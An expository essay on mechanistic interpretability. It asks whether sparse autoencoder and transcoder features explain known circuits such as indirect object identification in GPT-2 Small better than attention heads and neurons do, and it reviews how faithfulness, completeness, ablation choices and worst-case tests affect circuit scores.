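# Do sparse features explain known circuits better than attention heads and neurons do?

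## Circuits, heads, neurons and features

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network arrives at its outputs, based on its weights and internal activity. Many of its results describe a *circuit*, a subset of a model's parts and the connections between them that researchers think is responsible for one behaviour. The first circuits described in language models consisted mostly of attention heads, which are units built into the model's architecture. Since 2023, much of the field has instead worked with *features*, which are directions that a separate network learns when trained to split the model's activity into thousands of narrow pieces. The old circuits are useful for comparing the two because researchers who redo one with features can check the result against an existing explanation in terms of heads.

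### The parts of a transformer

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a number called a *logit* for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable it is as the next token. The difference between two tokens' logits determines how many times as probable one is as the other. If the logit of "Mary" is 3.56 above that of "John", then "Mary" is about 35 times as probable, because $e^{3.56}\approx 35$.

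Most of the classic circuits come from GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019. For each token, the model carries a vector of 768 numbers called the *residual stream*. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own. Each layer reads from it through a linear map and adds a result back in. The final vector is therefore the sum of the token's initial embedding and what each part of the model added, so it makes sense to ask how much one part contributed.

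Each layer contains 12 attention heads, which makes 144 in the whole model. L10H7, also written 10.7, is head 7 of layer 10, with the count starting at zero. A head moves information from earlier tokens to the current one, and its work falls into two halves. The QK circuit compares the current token with each token up to that point and produces the attention pattern, a set of weights that add up to one. The OV circuit fixes what the head writes when it attends to a given token. Leaving out scaling and normalisation, the output of a head at token $i$ is

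$$h_i=\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}\,W_{OV}\,x_j,\qquad A_{ij}=\mathrm{softmax}_j\left(x_i^{\top}W_{QK}\,x_j\right)$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at token $j$. Heads in different layers can also work together. What an early head writes may change where a later head attends (through its queries, computed at the current token, or its keys, computed at the tokens it looks back to), or it may change what the later head picks up and passes on (through its values).

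The MLP, a small network that works on each token separately, comes after the attention heads. In GPT-2 Small it multiplies the 768 numbers by a matrix to get 3,072, applies a nonlinear function to each of these, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to 768. The 3,072 numbers are the MLP activations, and the final 768 are the MLP output. Researchers have used the word "neuron" for a coordinate of either vector, which has caused trouble because only the MLP activations have a *privileged basis*, meaning that their coordinates are special because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. The coordinates of the MLP output have no such status, because one could rotate the whole residual stream, adjust the matrices that read and write it, and get a model that behaves identically.

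### Indirect object identification

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 Small continues a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object (IO). "John" is the subject (S), and the task, indirect object identification (IOI), is to name the person who has appeared only once. They generated prompts from 15 sentence frames, each in two orders. The example above follows the ABBA template (Mary, John, John, Mary), where A is the indirect object and B is the subject. The BABA template swaps the first two names, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". Over 100,000 such prompts, the model gave the indirect object a higher probability than the subject 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

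Wang and colleagues found the heads responsible by working backwards from the logits, using a method they call path patching. They ran the model on an IOI prompt, but replaced one head's output along one direct path with its output on a prompt with three unrelated names, and measured how much the logit difference changed. This led them to 26 heads in seven classes. In the table, S1 and S2 are the first and second mentions of the subject, and END is the last token of the prompt.

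| Class | Heads | Attends | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | from the token after S1 to S1 | a record that S came just before |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 3.0; 0.10 less cleanly | from S2 to S1 | that S is a repeat, and where S1 stands |
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9; 5.8 and 5.9 less cleanly | from S2 to the token after S1 | the same, by another route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | from END to S2 | a signal that turns name movers away from S |
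| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | from END to IO | a higher logit for IO |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | from END to IO | a lower logit for IO |
| Backup name mover | heads 0 and 7 of layer 9; heads 1, 2, 6 and 10 of layer 10; heads 2 and 9 of layer 11 | varies | mostly name-moving once the name movers are gone |

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) defines an *induction head* as an attention head that attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and raises the logit of the token it attends to. This makes the model more likely to continue [A][B] … [A] with [B]. The induction head relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which records the preceding token at each position.

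When the model reaches the second "John", the duplicate-token heads attend back to the first "John", and the induction heads attend to the token just after it. Both groups write that the name is a repeat, along with some information about where it first appeared. At the end of the prompt, the S-inhibition heads read this information by attending to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51, and their output enters the queries of the name movers. Without this input, the name movers would attend to any name and copy it. The altered queries reduce their attention to "John", so they attend mostly to "Mary" (0.59 on average) and raise her logit.

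Wang and colleagues tested the copying separately. When they passed the representation of a name through a name mover's OV matrix and computed the logits, the name ranked among the top five more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The negative name movers showed the same pattern with the sign reversed. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong, and L10H7 later became the standard example of copy suppression. They found the backup heads by accident. Removing all three name movers should have badly hurt the model's performance, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over the copying.

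Wang and colleagues tested how much of the behaviour the 26 heads account for by replacing the output of every other head with its average over prompts with unrelated names. The remaining circuit's logit difference came within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, a faithfulness of 87%. They left the MLPs running, so this figure doesn't measure what those layers contribute. The model could not perform the task when they removed every MLP after the first.

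The circuit did worse on a harder test. If it contains everything relevant, removing some of its heads should harm the circuit and the whole model equally. A search for the sets of heads whose removal produced the largest gap between the circuit and the model found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly the size of the original effect.

They also left a question open about what the S-inhibition heads write. By transplanting the output of these heads from altered prompts, Wang and colleagues separated a *token signal* (avoid the name "John") from a *positional signal* (avoid the place where the repeated name first stood). With the positional signal reversed and the token signal intact, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so that the model now preferred "John". With only the token signal reversed it stayed positive, at 1.77. The results fit a simple sum,

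$$\text{logit difference}\approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}}+0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

where each $S$ is 1 for an intact signal and −1 for a reversed one. So position counts for more than twice as much as identity. But position in what sense? It is not a count from the start of the text, since a longer opening left the logit difference where it was (3.57 against 3.56). Wang and colleagues expected it to be mostly the distance between the two mentions of the subject, said that they had no complete answer, and named this as one of the most interesting directions for further work. The head-level account says which heads carry the signal and how much it matters, without saying what it consists of.

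### Why one head or neuron may do several jobs

An account in terms of heads might stall at such a point partly because a head may have more than one job. Researchers first became familiar with this problem in neurons. In a one-layer language model, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (*Towards Monosemanticity*, 2023) found an MLP neuron (a coordinate of the MLP activations) that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a unit *polysemantic*.

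The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a model can represent more properties of its input than it has dimensions by giving each property its own direction and letting the directions overlap a little. In a space of $n$ dimensions, only $n$ directions can be perpendicular to one another, but the number that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with $n$. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a small network to store five properties in two dimensions. When the properties were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. As the properties were made rarer, it stored four in opposite pairs, then all five as the points of a pentagon. The overlap causes interference, because one active property looks like faint activity in its neighbours. Rare properties seldom occur together, so the interference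 does little harm.

Superposition is probably not the only reason a single neuron responds to unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues give an example in which a model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and must distinguish four equally common situations, each with a different correct next token. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the model's average loss is $\tfrac34\ln 3\approx 0.82$. If it fires in two, the loss falls to $\ln 2\approx 0.69$. Training for next-token prediction can therefore favour a neuron that responds to several situations, even without superposition.

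The evidence for attention heads is similar, though some of it relies on sparse features, the tool being evaluated. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) examined the ten learned features most closely tied to each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads and found only 14 heads whose features all belonged together. From this they estimate that about 90% of the heads do at least two different things. They also checked one head, L10H2, without using features, and found that removing it hurt the copying of digits and the completion of web addresses more than removing any other head in its layer.

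Several heads can also share one job. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained thousands of very narrow heads to substitute for attention layers. About a quarter of the narrow heads corresponded to several original heads at once. One that predicts "you" by induction drew almost equally on two heads of the model Pythia-160M. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses a method that splits up a model's weights instead of its activations, and the components it finds in attention layers usually span several heads too.

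### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If the meaningful directions do not line up with heads or neurons, one can try to learn them. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a network that takes an activation vector $\mathbf a$ and rebuilds it as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. In the standard form, which Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) set out in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, an encoder first computes how strongly each feature is active:

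$$\mathbf f=\mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_{enc}(\mathbf a-\mathbf b_{dec})+\mathbf b_{enc}\right)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A decoder then adds up the feature directions $\mathbf d_j$, which are the columns of $W_{dec}$, in those proportions:

$$\hat{\mathbf a}=\sum_{j=1}^{m} f_j\,\mathbf d_j+\mathbf b_{dec}$$

Training minimises $\lVert\mathbf a-\hat{\mathbf a}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j f_j$ over a large number of activations. The first term penalises reconstruction error and the second penalises feature activity, which pushes the network to reconstruct each activation from few features. The number of features $m$ is usually several times the number of dimensions of $\mathbf a$. Training uses no labels, so a person decides afterwards what a feature responds to by looking at the texts on which it is active.

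Suppose, for example, that the activation has two coordinates and the dictionary has three features, for citations, HTTP requests and Korean text. Their directions are 120 degrees apart: $\mathbf d_1=(1,\,0)$, $\mathbf d_2=(-0.5,\,0.87)$ and $\mathbf d_3=(-0.5,\,-0.87)$. Let the encoder use the same three directions, and set the biases to zero. For the activation $(2,\,0.3)$, the encoder computes 2, −0.74 and −1.26. ReLU sets the two negative numbers to zero, so only the citation feature is active, with strength 2, and the reconstruction is $(2,\,0)$. The first coordinate alone cannot separate HTTP requests from Korean text, because both lower it by the same amount.

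If a citation and an HTTP request occur together, each with strength 2, the activation is about $(1,\,1.73)$. The encoder computes 1, 1 and −2, and the reconstruction is $(0.5,\,0.87)$, half the actual activation. The method depends on such coincidences being rare.

The *error term*, $\boldsymbol\varepsilon=\mathbf a-\hat{\mathbf a}$, is the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to rebuild. In the first case, it is $(0,\,0.3)$. Researchers can *splice in* the reconstruction, running the model with $\hat{\mathbf a}$ in place of $\mathbf a$, and measure how much performance suffers. Or they can add the error back, so that features and error together give the original activation exactly. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), for instance, keeps the error from the original prompt fixed in its SAE experiments, and the model gives the same outputs with SAEs as without them. Adding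 the error back preserves the behaviour, but nobody can interpret the error term, so any part of the behaviour that passes through it remains unexplained.

SAEs describe the model's state at one place, which makes it awkward to follow a computation through an MLP. A *transcoder* has nearly the same form but a different target: it takes the MLP's input $\mathbf x$ and learns to predict the MLP's output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, define it by

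$$\mathbf z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\mathbf x+\mathbf b_{enc}),\qquad \mathrm{TC}(\mathbf x)=W_{dec}\mathbf z+\mathbf b_{dec}$$

and train it to minimise $\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf x)-\mathrm{TC}(\mathbf x)\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert\mathbf z\rVert_1$. It can then stand in for the MLP, with an error term of its own wherever the two disagree.

Transcoders make the connections between features partly independent of the prompt. The direct contribution of feature $i$ in one transcoder to feature $k$ in a later one, on the same token, is $z_i\,(\mathbf d_i\cdot\mathbf e_k)$, where $\mathbf d_i$ is the direction the earlier feature writes and $\mathbf e_k$ is the direction the later one reads. Only the activation $z_i$ depends on the text. With SAEs on either side of an MLP, an experiment on one prompt might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature, without showing whether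 English surnames would do the same. A transcoder's weights give direct evidence on that question, provided that the transcoder imitates the MLP well enough.

### What features would have to add

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) argue in *Sparse Feature Circuits* that heads and neurons are polysemantic and hard to interpret, while features, which are finer units, let researchers understand mechanisms they did not anticipate. For a circuit that researchers have already described, the advantage of features could be a more faithful, complete or predictive account.

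A more faithful account of IOI would preserve more than 87% of the logit difference when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Features are at a disadvantage here, because the outputs of an attention layer's 12 heads add up exactly to the layer's output, while features do so only when the error term is included. Features may also have an advantage, because a feature circuit can include only the part of a head that does the relevant job.

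If an account of a circuit were more complete, removing that circuit would leave the model with fewer other ways to do the task. Backup heads show how much a list of heads can miss, and a dictionary for a whole attention layer might capture a function that many heads share.

Another test of an explanation is whether it correctly predicts the model's behavior on new prompts. The head-level account has already produced a successful prediction. Wang and colleagues reasoned that the circuit detects repeated names, so they added a sentence that mentions the indirect object a second time. The share of prompts on which the model preferred the subject rose from 0.7% to 23.4%, while an extra mention of the subject had no such effect. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit. An account that specified what the positional signal consists of should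 predict more, because it would identify which small rewordings disturb that signal.

A sceptic will object that features mostly rename what researchers already knew, while adding many more units to analyse. Learning that an induction head writes "induction features", for example, adds little. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* builds its feature circuits from 26 SAEs with a total of 425,984 features, for a model of about two billion parameters. Between 10,700 and 31,100 of these features receive some credit on a single example before any selection. Makelov and colleagues also point out that there is no list of the model's true features to check a dictionary against, and Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

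In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) question whether a learned dictionary is needed at all. On subject–verb agreement, they find circuits of MLP activations that are as small and faithful as circuits of SAE features, without training an extra network or including an error term. They add that learned features also have mixed meanings, because one concept may split into several features, or a specific feature may absorb cases that belong to a general one. They did not test IOI or induction, so their result does not settle the question for circuits made of attention heads. But to show an advantage, features now have to outperform well-chosen neurons as well as heads.

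## Scoring an explanation of a circuit

Comparing heads, neurons and features requires scores that apply to all three. The usual scores start from a measure $m$ of the behaviour, such as the average logit difference. Researchers compute $m$ for the whole model $M$, for the circuit $C$ with everything outside it ablated, and for the *empty circuit* $\varnothing$, which is the model with every part ablated.

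### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Faithfulness is the share of the behaviour that remains when only the circuit is intact. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB* (the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark), define it as

$$\text{faithfulness}(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Completeness has the same form, but with the circuit ablated and everything else, $\overline C$, left intact. Arora and colleagues write it as

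$$\text{completeness}(C)=\frac{m(\overline C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1. Its completeness is 0, because ablating it does as much damage as ablating everything. Confusingly, a higher completeness score means a less complete circuit.

Both scores depend on the empty circuit. In an invented example, the logit difference is 3.6 for the full model, 3.1 for the circuit and 0.4 for the empty circuit, so faithfulness is $(3.1-0.4)/(3.6-0.4)\approx 0.84$. If the empty circuit had a logit difference of −0.5 instead, faithfulness would be $(3.1+0.5)/(3.6+0.5)\approx 0.88$, even though the circuit and the model perform the same.

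Wang and colleagues defined the terms differently in their original work on IOI. They measured faithfulness as the gap $|F(M)-F(C)|$, where $F$ is the average logit difference. Their 87% is the ratio $F(C)/F(M)$, with no score subtracted for the empty circuit, so it can't be compared directly with a normalised score for a feature circuit.

Their version of completeness was much more demanding. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, the gap

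$$|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$$

should be small, where $C\setminus K$ is the circuit without the parts in $K$. They explain the reason with a model that runs two identical circuits side by side and gives the right answer if either works. One of the two is perfectly faithful alone, but if researchers remove it, the model still succeeds while their circuit has nothing left. When $K$ is the whole circuit, the gap becomes $|F(\varnothing)-F(M\setminus C)|$, which is the numerator of the newer completeness score. The newer score therefore checks only one of the subsets that Wang and colleagues had in mind. A feature circuit can do well on it without ever facing the kind of search that produced the gap of 3.09 in the head circuit.

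*Minimality* is the requirement that a circuit contain no idle parts. For each part $v$, there should be some set $K$ of other parts such that removing $v$ as well makes a large difference:

$$|F(C\setminus (K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)|$$

The test includes the set $K$ because backup components can hide the effect of removing a component. In the model with two identical circuits, removing part of one changes nothing until the other is removed. Every head in the IOI circuit passed, but the test was easy to pass, since some heads changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value.

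Backup heads also distort the scores of individual parts. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) measured how much the IOI logit difference fell when they replaced the output of one group of heads with its output on another prompt. The backup name movers scored 0.74 and the name movers 0.14, because the backups filled in for the name movers. When they held selected later heads at their original values to prevent them from compensating, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. Attribution methods that score features one at a time can make the same error.

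Vaidyanathan and colleagues measure necessity with a score called *kill*, which is one minus the completeness score, so 1 is best. Their *net* score is kill minus the average damage that removing the same circuit does to the model's other tasks. They tested only attention heads, but features ought to have their clearest advantage on a score like net, because removing a narrow feature should do less damage to other tasks than removing a head that contributes to several.

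### What replaces the ablated parts

The simplest ablation sets a part's output to zero. Wang and colleagues avoided this because zero is arbitrary, later parts of the model may rely on a head's average output as a constant, and zeroing gave noisy results. They used *mean ablation*, which substitutes the part's average output over a set of reference prompts. *Resampling*, also called counterfactual ablation or activation patching, substitutes the part's output on one other prompt. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* also lists "optimal ablation", which substitutes a constant chosen to minimise the model's loss, and adding random noise to the input embeddings.

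Mean ablation and resampling remove only the information that varies among the reference prompts. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over prompts with three unrelated names. Every IOI prompt contains a repeated name, so averaging over IOI prompts would have preserved the information that a name is repeated, which is part of what the circuit has to compute. They also averaged within each sentence frame to keep the grammatical role of each position the same.

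Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) conclude in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the choice of ablation helps define the task. An IOI circuit has to include whatever leads the model to produce a name at all if it is tested with zero ablation, but only has to choose the right name if it is tested with mean ablation over three-name prompts.

Miller and colleagues show the same thing in a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so its true workings are known. It computes what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One connection, from the input to an attention head, matters only because it carries the positions of the tokens. Positions are the same in every prompt, so the connection seems unnecessary under resampling, which leaves them intact, but becomes essential under zero ablation, which destroys them. Earlier researchers had scored three automatic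 circuit-finding methods against the zero-ablation answer, although the methods used resampling or an approximation to it. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on connections, as the third already did. When they scored all three against the resampling answer, each recovered the circuit perfectly.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) gives a reasonable defence of mean ablation. Ablation can push activations to values the model would never produce, but this should hurt performance much more often than it helps, so a high score is unlikely to be an accident. The paper also found that mean ablation leads to much more complete circuits than activation patching. However, the IOI circuit contains a case where ablation improves performance.

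### How far the IOI score moves

Researchers also have to choose between ablating *nodes* and ablating *edges*. A node is a part of the model, such as a head, and ablating it changes what every later part receives from it. An edge is the connection between two parts, and ablating it changes only what the later part receives from the earlier one. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same combination of methods. They then rescored the same IOI circuit using different methods.

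| Original choice | Alternative | Effect on the IOI score |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate nodes | Ablate edges | Substantially higher |
| Mean ablation | Resampling | Lower, though clearly so only for nodes |
| Keep heads only at the token positions where they matter | Keep them at all positions or none | Lower |
| Mix the ABBA and BABA templates | Score them separately | Higher for BABA than for ABBA |
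| About seven reference prompts per sentence frame | More reference prompts | Higher |
| Divide the average logit differences | Average the ratio for each prompt | Substantially higher |

Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below zero. Edge ablation at specific token positions most closely matches what Wang and colleagues proposed, and its median score was well over 100%. This means the circuit alone separates the two names more strongly than the whole model does, which is also a failure to reproduce the model.

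The scores also varied widely between prompts. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. This could happen if, for example, the model's logit difference on a prompt were 0.01 and the circuit's were 2, which would give a score of 20,000%. Averaging these ratios gives a lot of weight to the few prompts on which the model barely prefers one answer, which is a good reason to divide the circuit's average logit difference by the model's instead. But that score can be close to 100% even if the circuit's logit difference is far too large or too small on individual prompts.

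Scoring a circuit by its edges instead of its nodes can raise or lower the score. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied five Pythia models on a copying task, where the model has to repeat a token that followed the same sequence earlier in the prompt. Keeping every outgoing edge of the circuit's nodes, instead of only the edges the search had selected, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. On IOI, however, Miller and colleagues got higher scores with edges. No fixed correction converts one kind of score into the other, so heads and features need to be scored with the same procedure to be compared.

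The measure of behaviour matters as well. The logit difference in IOI depends on only two names, so it can stay high while the circuit moves most of the probability to some other word. The *KL divergence* compares the whole output. If the model gives token $t$ the probability $p(t)$ and the circuit gives it $q(t)$, the divergence is

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_t p(t)\ln\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

which is zero when the two agree exactly and grows as the circuit assigns too little probability to what the model expects. It is a stricter test, and perhaps too strict for someone who only wants to know how the model chooses between two names.

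In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether faithfulness ranks circuits correctly, even if its absolute value is unreliable. They swapped some parts of published circuits for parts outside them, producing many altered circuits of equal size. For each pair of circuits, they checked whether the one with the better faithfulness score (by KL divergence) also matched the model's answers more often on 100 new prompts.

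On IOI, resampling ranked 6.1% of the pairs of altered circuits wrongly, compared with 24.7% for mean ablation and 19.5% for zero ablation. On the greater-than task, where the model must complete a span of years with a later year, zero ablation ranked 53.4% of pairs wrongly, which is no better than chance. For this task, Geng and colleagues counted how often a circuit gave a valid later year rather than how often it matched the model. In the wrongly ranked pairs, the higher-scoring circuit gave a valid year 25.5 percentage points less often on average than the lower-scoring one.

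Geng and colleagues used resampling to obtain the circuits' answers on the new prompts, which gave faithfulness scores based on resampling an advantage. Mean and zero ablation did worse partly because the ablation methods disagree with each other. But this can't explain the errors that occurred when both the scores and the answers used resampling. Those errors were more common among circuits found by automatic methods, at 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs depending on the method. Geng and colleagues attribute them to the altered inputs a circuit receives when everything around it changes. When they restored some of the original signals in 100 selected persistent cases, 96 of the rankings reversed. A lead of a few hundredths in faithfulness is therefore weak evidence that a feature circuit is better than a head circuit.

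### Comparing circuits of different sizes

A faithfulness score also depends on how many units researchers include in the circuit. They usually keep the units whose attribution is above a threshold. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports feature circuits with a faithfulness of 3.48 on one kind of ambiguous sentence in Pythia-70M and 0.07 on another kind in a Gemma model. As the threshold was lowered and more features were included, faithfulness approached 1 slowly and unevenly. Neither score is strong evidence about features in general, because each was measured at only one threshold.

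Mueller and colleagues therefore score the whole curve. Let $C_k$ be the circuit that a method finds when it may use a share $k$ of the model's edges, and let $f(C_k)$ be its faithfulness. Their two scores are the *integrated circuit performance ratio* (CPR) and the *integrated circuit-model distance* (CMD):

$$\text{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk,\qquad \text{CMD}=\int_0^1 |1-f(C_k)|\,dk$$

In practice, they measure faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and join the points with straight lines. A higher CPR is better, and the best CMD is 0.

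"MIB: A Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark" uses two scores because researchers had been using faithfulness for two purposes. Some want to find the parts that help the model perform a task, which the circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures. Others want to find every part that affects performance, whether it helps or hurts, which the circuit-model distance (CMD) measures. A circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) that leaves out the negative name mover heads can outperform the full model, which raises its CPR but worsens its CMD. CMD is the better score for judging an explanation, because an account of IOI without the copy suppression those heads perform omits part of what the model does.

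On IOI in GPT-2 Small, randomly chosen circuits had a CMD of 0.75. Circuits that Mueller and colleagues found by edge attribution had a CMD of 0.03 when they searched with counterfactual ablation and 0.28 when they searched with mean ablation. They evaluated all the circuits with counterfactual ablation, so part of the gap between 0.03 and 0.28 comes from using the same ablation to find and test a circuit, much as Miller and colleagues would expect.

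Vaidyanathan and colleagues object that both integrals weight all circuit sizes equally. Half of the area comes from circuits with 50% to 100% of the edges, where almost any method does well, and less than a hundredth comes from circuits with 1% or fewer. Yet a person could hope to understand only the small circuits. They propose measuring the area with circuit size on a logarithmic scale, which seems better for comparing features with heads.

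To put different kinds of circuits on the same axis, Mueller and colleagues use a weighted edge count:

$$|C|=\sum_{(u,v)\in C}\frac{|N_u\cap N_C|}{|N_u|}$$

Here $(u,v)$ is an edge from part $u$ to part $v$, $N_u$ is the set of neurons in $u$, and $N_C$ is the set of neurons in the circuit. A "neuron" is any coordinate of a vector, including an MLP output. If a circuit includes 1 of the 768 coordinates of an MLP's output, each edge leaving that MLP counts as 1/768 of an edge. Including a whole node adds all of its outgoing edges to the count, which is probably why node circuits scored poorly (a CMD of 0.36 on the same IOI task, again with counterfactual ablation).

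The formula divides by the number of units available, which is a problem for learned dictionaries. In another invented example, one circuit has 150 features from a dictionary of 24,576, and an equally faithful circuit has 120 neurons out of 3,072 MLP activations. The neuron circuit is smaller by count, but the feature circuit is smaller by share, at 0.6% against 3.9%. If the dictionary doubles in size and the circuit still needs 150 features, its share falls to 0.3%, even though there are just as many features to interpret.

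Another option is to count the bits needed to specify which units belong to the circuit, $\log_2\binom{n}{k}$ for $k$ units out of $n$. By this measure, the invented feature circuit takes about 1,310 bits and the neuron circuit about 730. A larger dictionary now increases the number of bits, but only slightly. A raw count of units is probably the best guide to how much work a person must do, provided that each unit is about equally easy to interpret. If a feature has one clear meaning and a neuron has four, then 150 features might be the simpler explanation.

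Any fair count has to include several other things:

- **Error terms.** Arora and colleagues let an SAE's error term enter a circuit as one more node. This node is an entire vector, so counting it as equal to one feature flatters the feature circuit. It is more informative to report faithfulness with and without the error terms.
- **The dictionary itself.** A dictionary with 24,576 features for a vector of 768 numbers has about 38 million weights, roughly a third as many as GPT-2 Small. One for each of the 12 layers would add up to nearly four times the size of the model. Neurons need no extra parameters.
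- **Parts included for free.** *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* gives its Pythia circuits the embedding and all layer-0 features without counting them. Head circuits get similar help, since Wang and colleagues left every MLP running.
- **Token positions.** The 26 heads of the IOI circuit are 18% of the heads in GPT-2 Small, but only 1.1% of the pairs of a head and a token position. Arora and colleagues count a neuron or feature again for each position where they use it, so comparing their totals with "26 heads" would be misleading.

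### Predicting behaviour on new prompts

Researchers usually measure faithfulness and completeness on the same kind of prompt they used to find the circuit. A predictive test uses prompts that played no part in building the explanation. Researchers work out what the explanation implies for these prompts before running the model on them.

This kind of test also guards against reading too much into which parts a circuit contains. Bayat Makou and colleagues searched for circuits separately on common and rare tokens and obtained 75 circuits for the same copying task. The circuits for different token frequencies had noticeably different edges, but each worked about as well on the other frequencies. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the frequency groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Their method could detect real differences, as it did in small transformers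 they had trained to follow two separate rules. They did not study features, but the same caution applies to them. If a feature circuit for IOI passes through components other than the 26 heads, that alone is not evidence of a different mechanism.

The head-level IOI circuit's output can differ greatly from the model's even on ordinary prompts from the original task. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) searched for the worst cases by combining 1,000 IOI prompts with 1,000 three-name prompts that supplied the resampled activations. Over the million combinations, the KL divergence between model and circuit averaged 5.15 and reached 14.64. In the worst case, the prompt was "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to", and the model's top choice was "Tiffany" while the circuit's was "them".

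This test is harsher than the original one because the two prompts could mention different places and objects. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso reply that the explanation of the circuit doesn't depend on the place or the object. When they matched places and objects as in the original data, the average fell to 0.59, but the maximum was still 8.83, about 15 standard deviations above the average. In some of these cases, the circuit predicted the subject with high confidence while the model predicted the indirect object. The greater-than circuit never exceeded 0.60 on matched prompts, so circuits made of heads and MLPs don't always have bad worst cases.

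They noticed that the IOI circuit did especially badly when the gift was a kiss or a necklace, and suggested that parts outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. This may be right, but basketballs appear in four of their ten worst combinations, and the data contained only eight objects. A dictionary could help test this explanation, since one could look for features active on "kiss" and "necklace" and see whether they affect the choice of name.

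They also calculated how many prompts a worst-case test needs. With 1,282 independent samples, there is a 95% chance that the sample's 96th percentile is at least as high as the true 95th percentile. This is few enough that researchers could report a high percentile alongside every average.

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) changed the task in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Wang and colleagues had summarised the circuit as a procedure: find the names, discard any that are duplicated, and output the one that remains. If a prompt mentions the indirect object a second time, this procedure has no name left to output. Wang and colleagues had tried such prompts only on the full model. Nainani and colleagues also ran the circuit on them, and called them DoubleIO. In their TripleIO prompts, the indirect object occurs three times and the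 subject twice, so a model that suppresses the most repeated name should give the wrong answer.

| Prompts | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The model got worse, as one would expect if it relies on detecting duplicates, but it still preferred the right name on average. The circuit hardly got worse, and on TripleIO it did slightly better than on the original task. So the procedure in words underestimates the model's performance, while the ablated circuit overestimates it. These are different explanations, so a predictive test has to specify which one it is testing.

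The circuit's success was an artefact of ablation. In the original prompts, only the subject is repeated, so the circuit includes paths into the duplicate-token heads only from the subject's second mention (S2). DoubleIO prompts also repeat the indirect object, but mean ablation removes the paths from its second mention. The duplicate-token heads then detect only the subject's repetition, and the S-inhibition heads suppress the subject every time. Nainani and colleagues call this *S2 hacking*. In the full model, the S-inhibition head L8H6 attends about equally to the second mentions of both names, but in the circuit it attends more than twice as much to the subject's.

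The heads held up much better: when Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on the changed prompts, they found the same 26. Adding 10 edges to the original 110 for DoubleIO and 20 for TripleIO brought the circuit's logit difference down to 77% and 79% of the model's, respectively. The original circuit had the right heads but lacked connections that its own prompts could not have revealed. A feature circuit derived only from standard IOI prompts will also miss such connections, however fine its units are.

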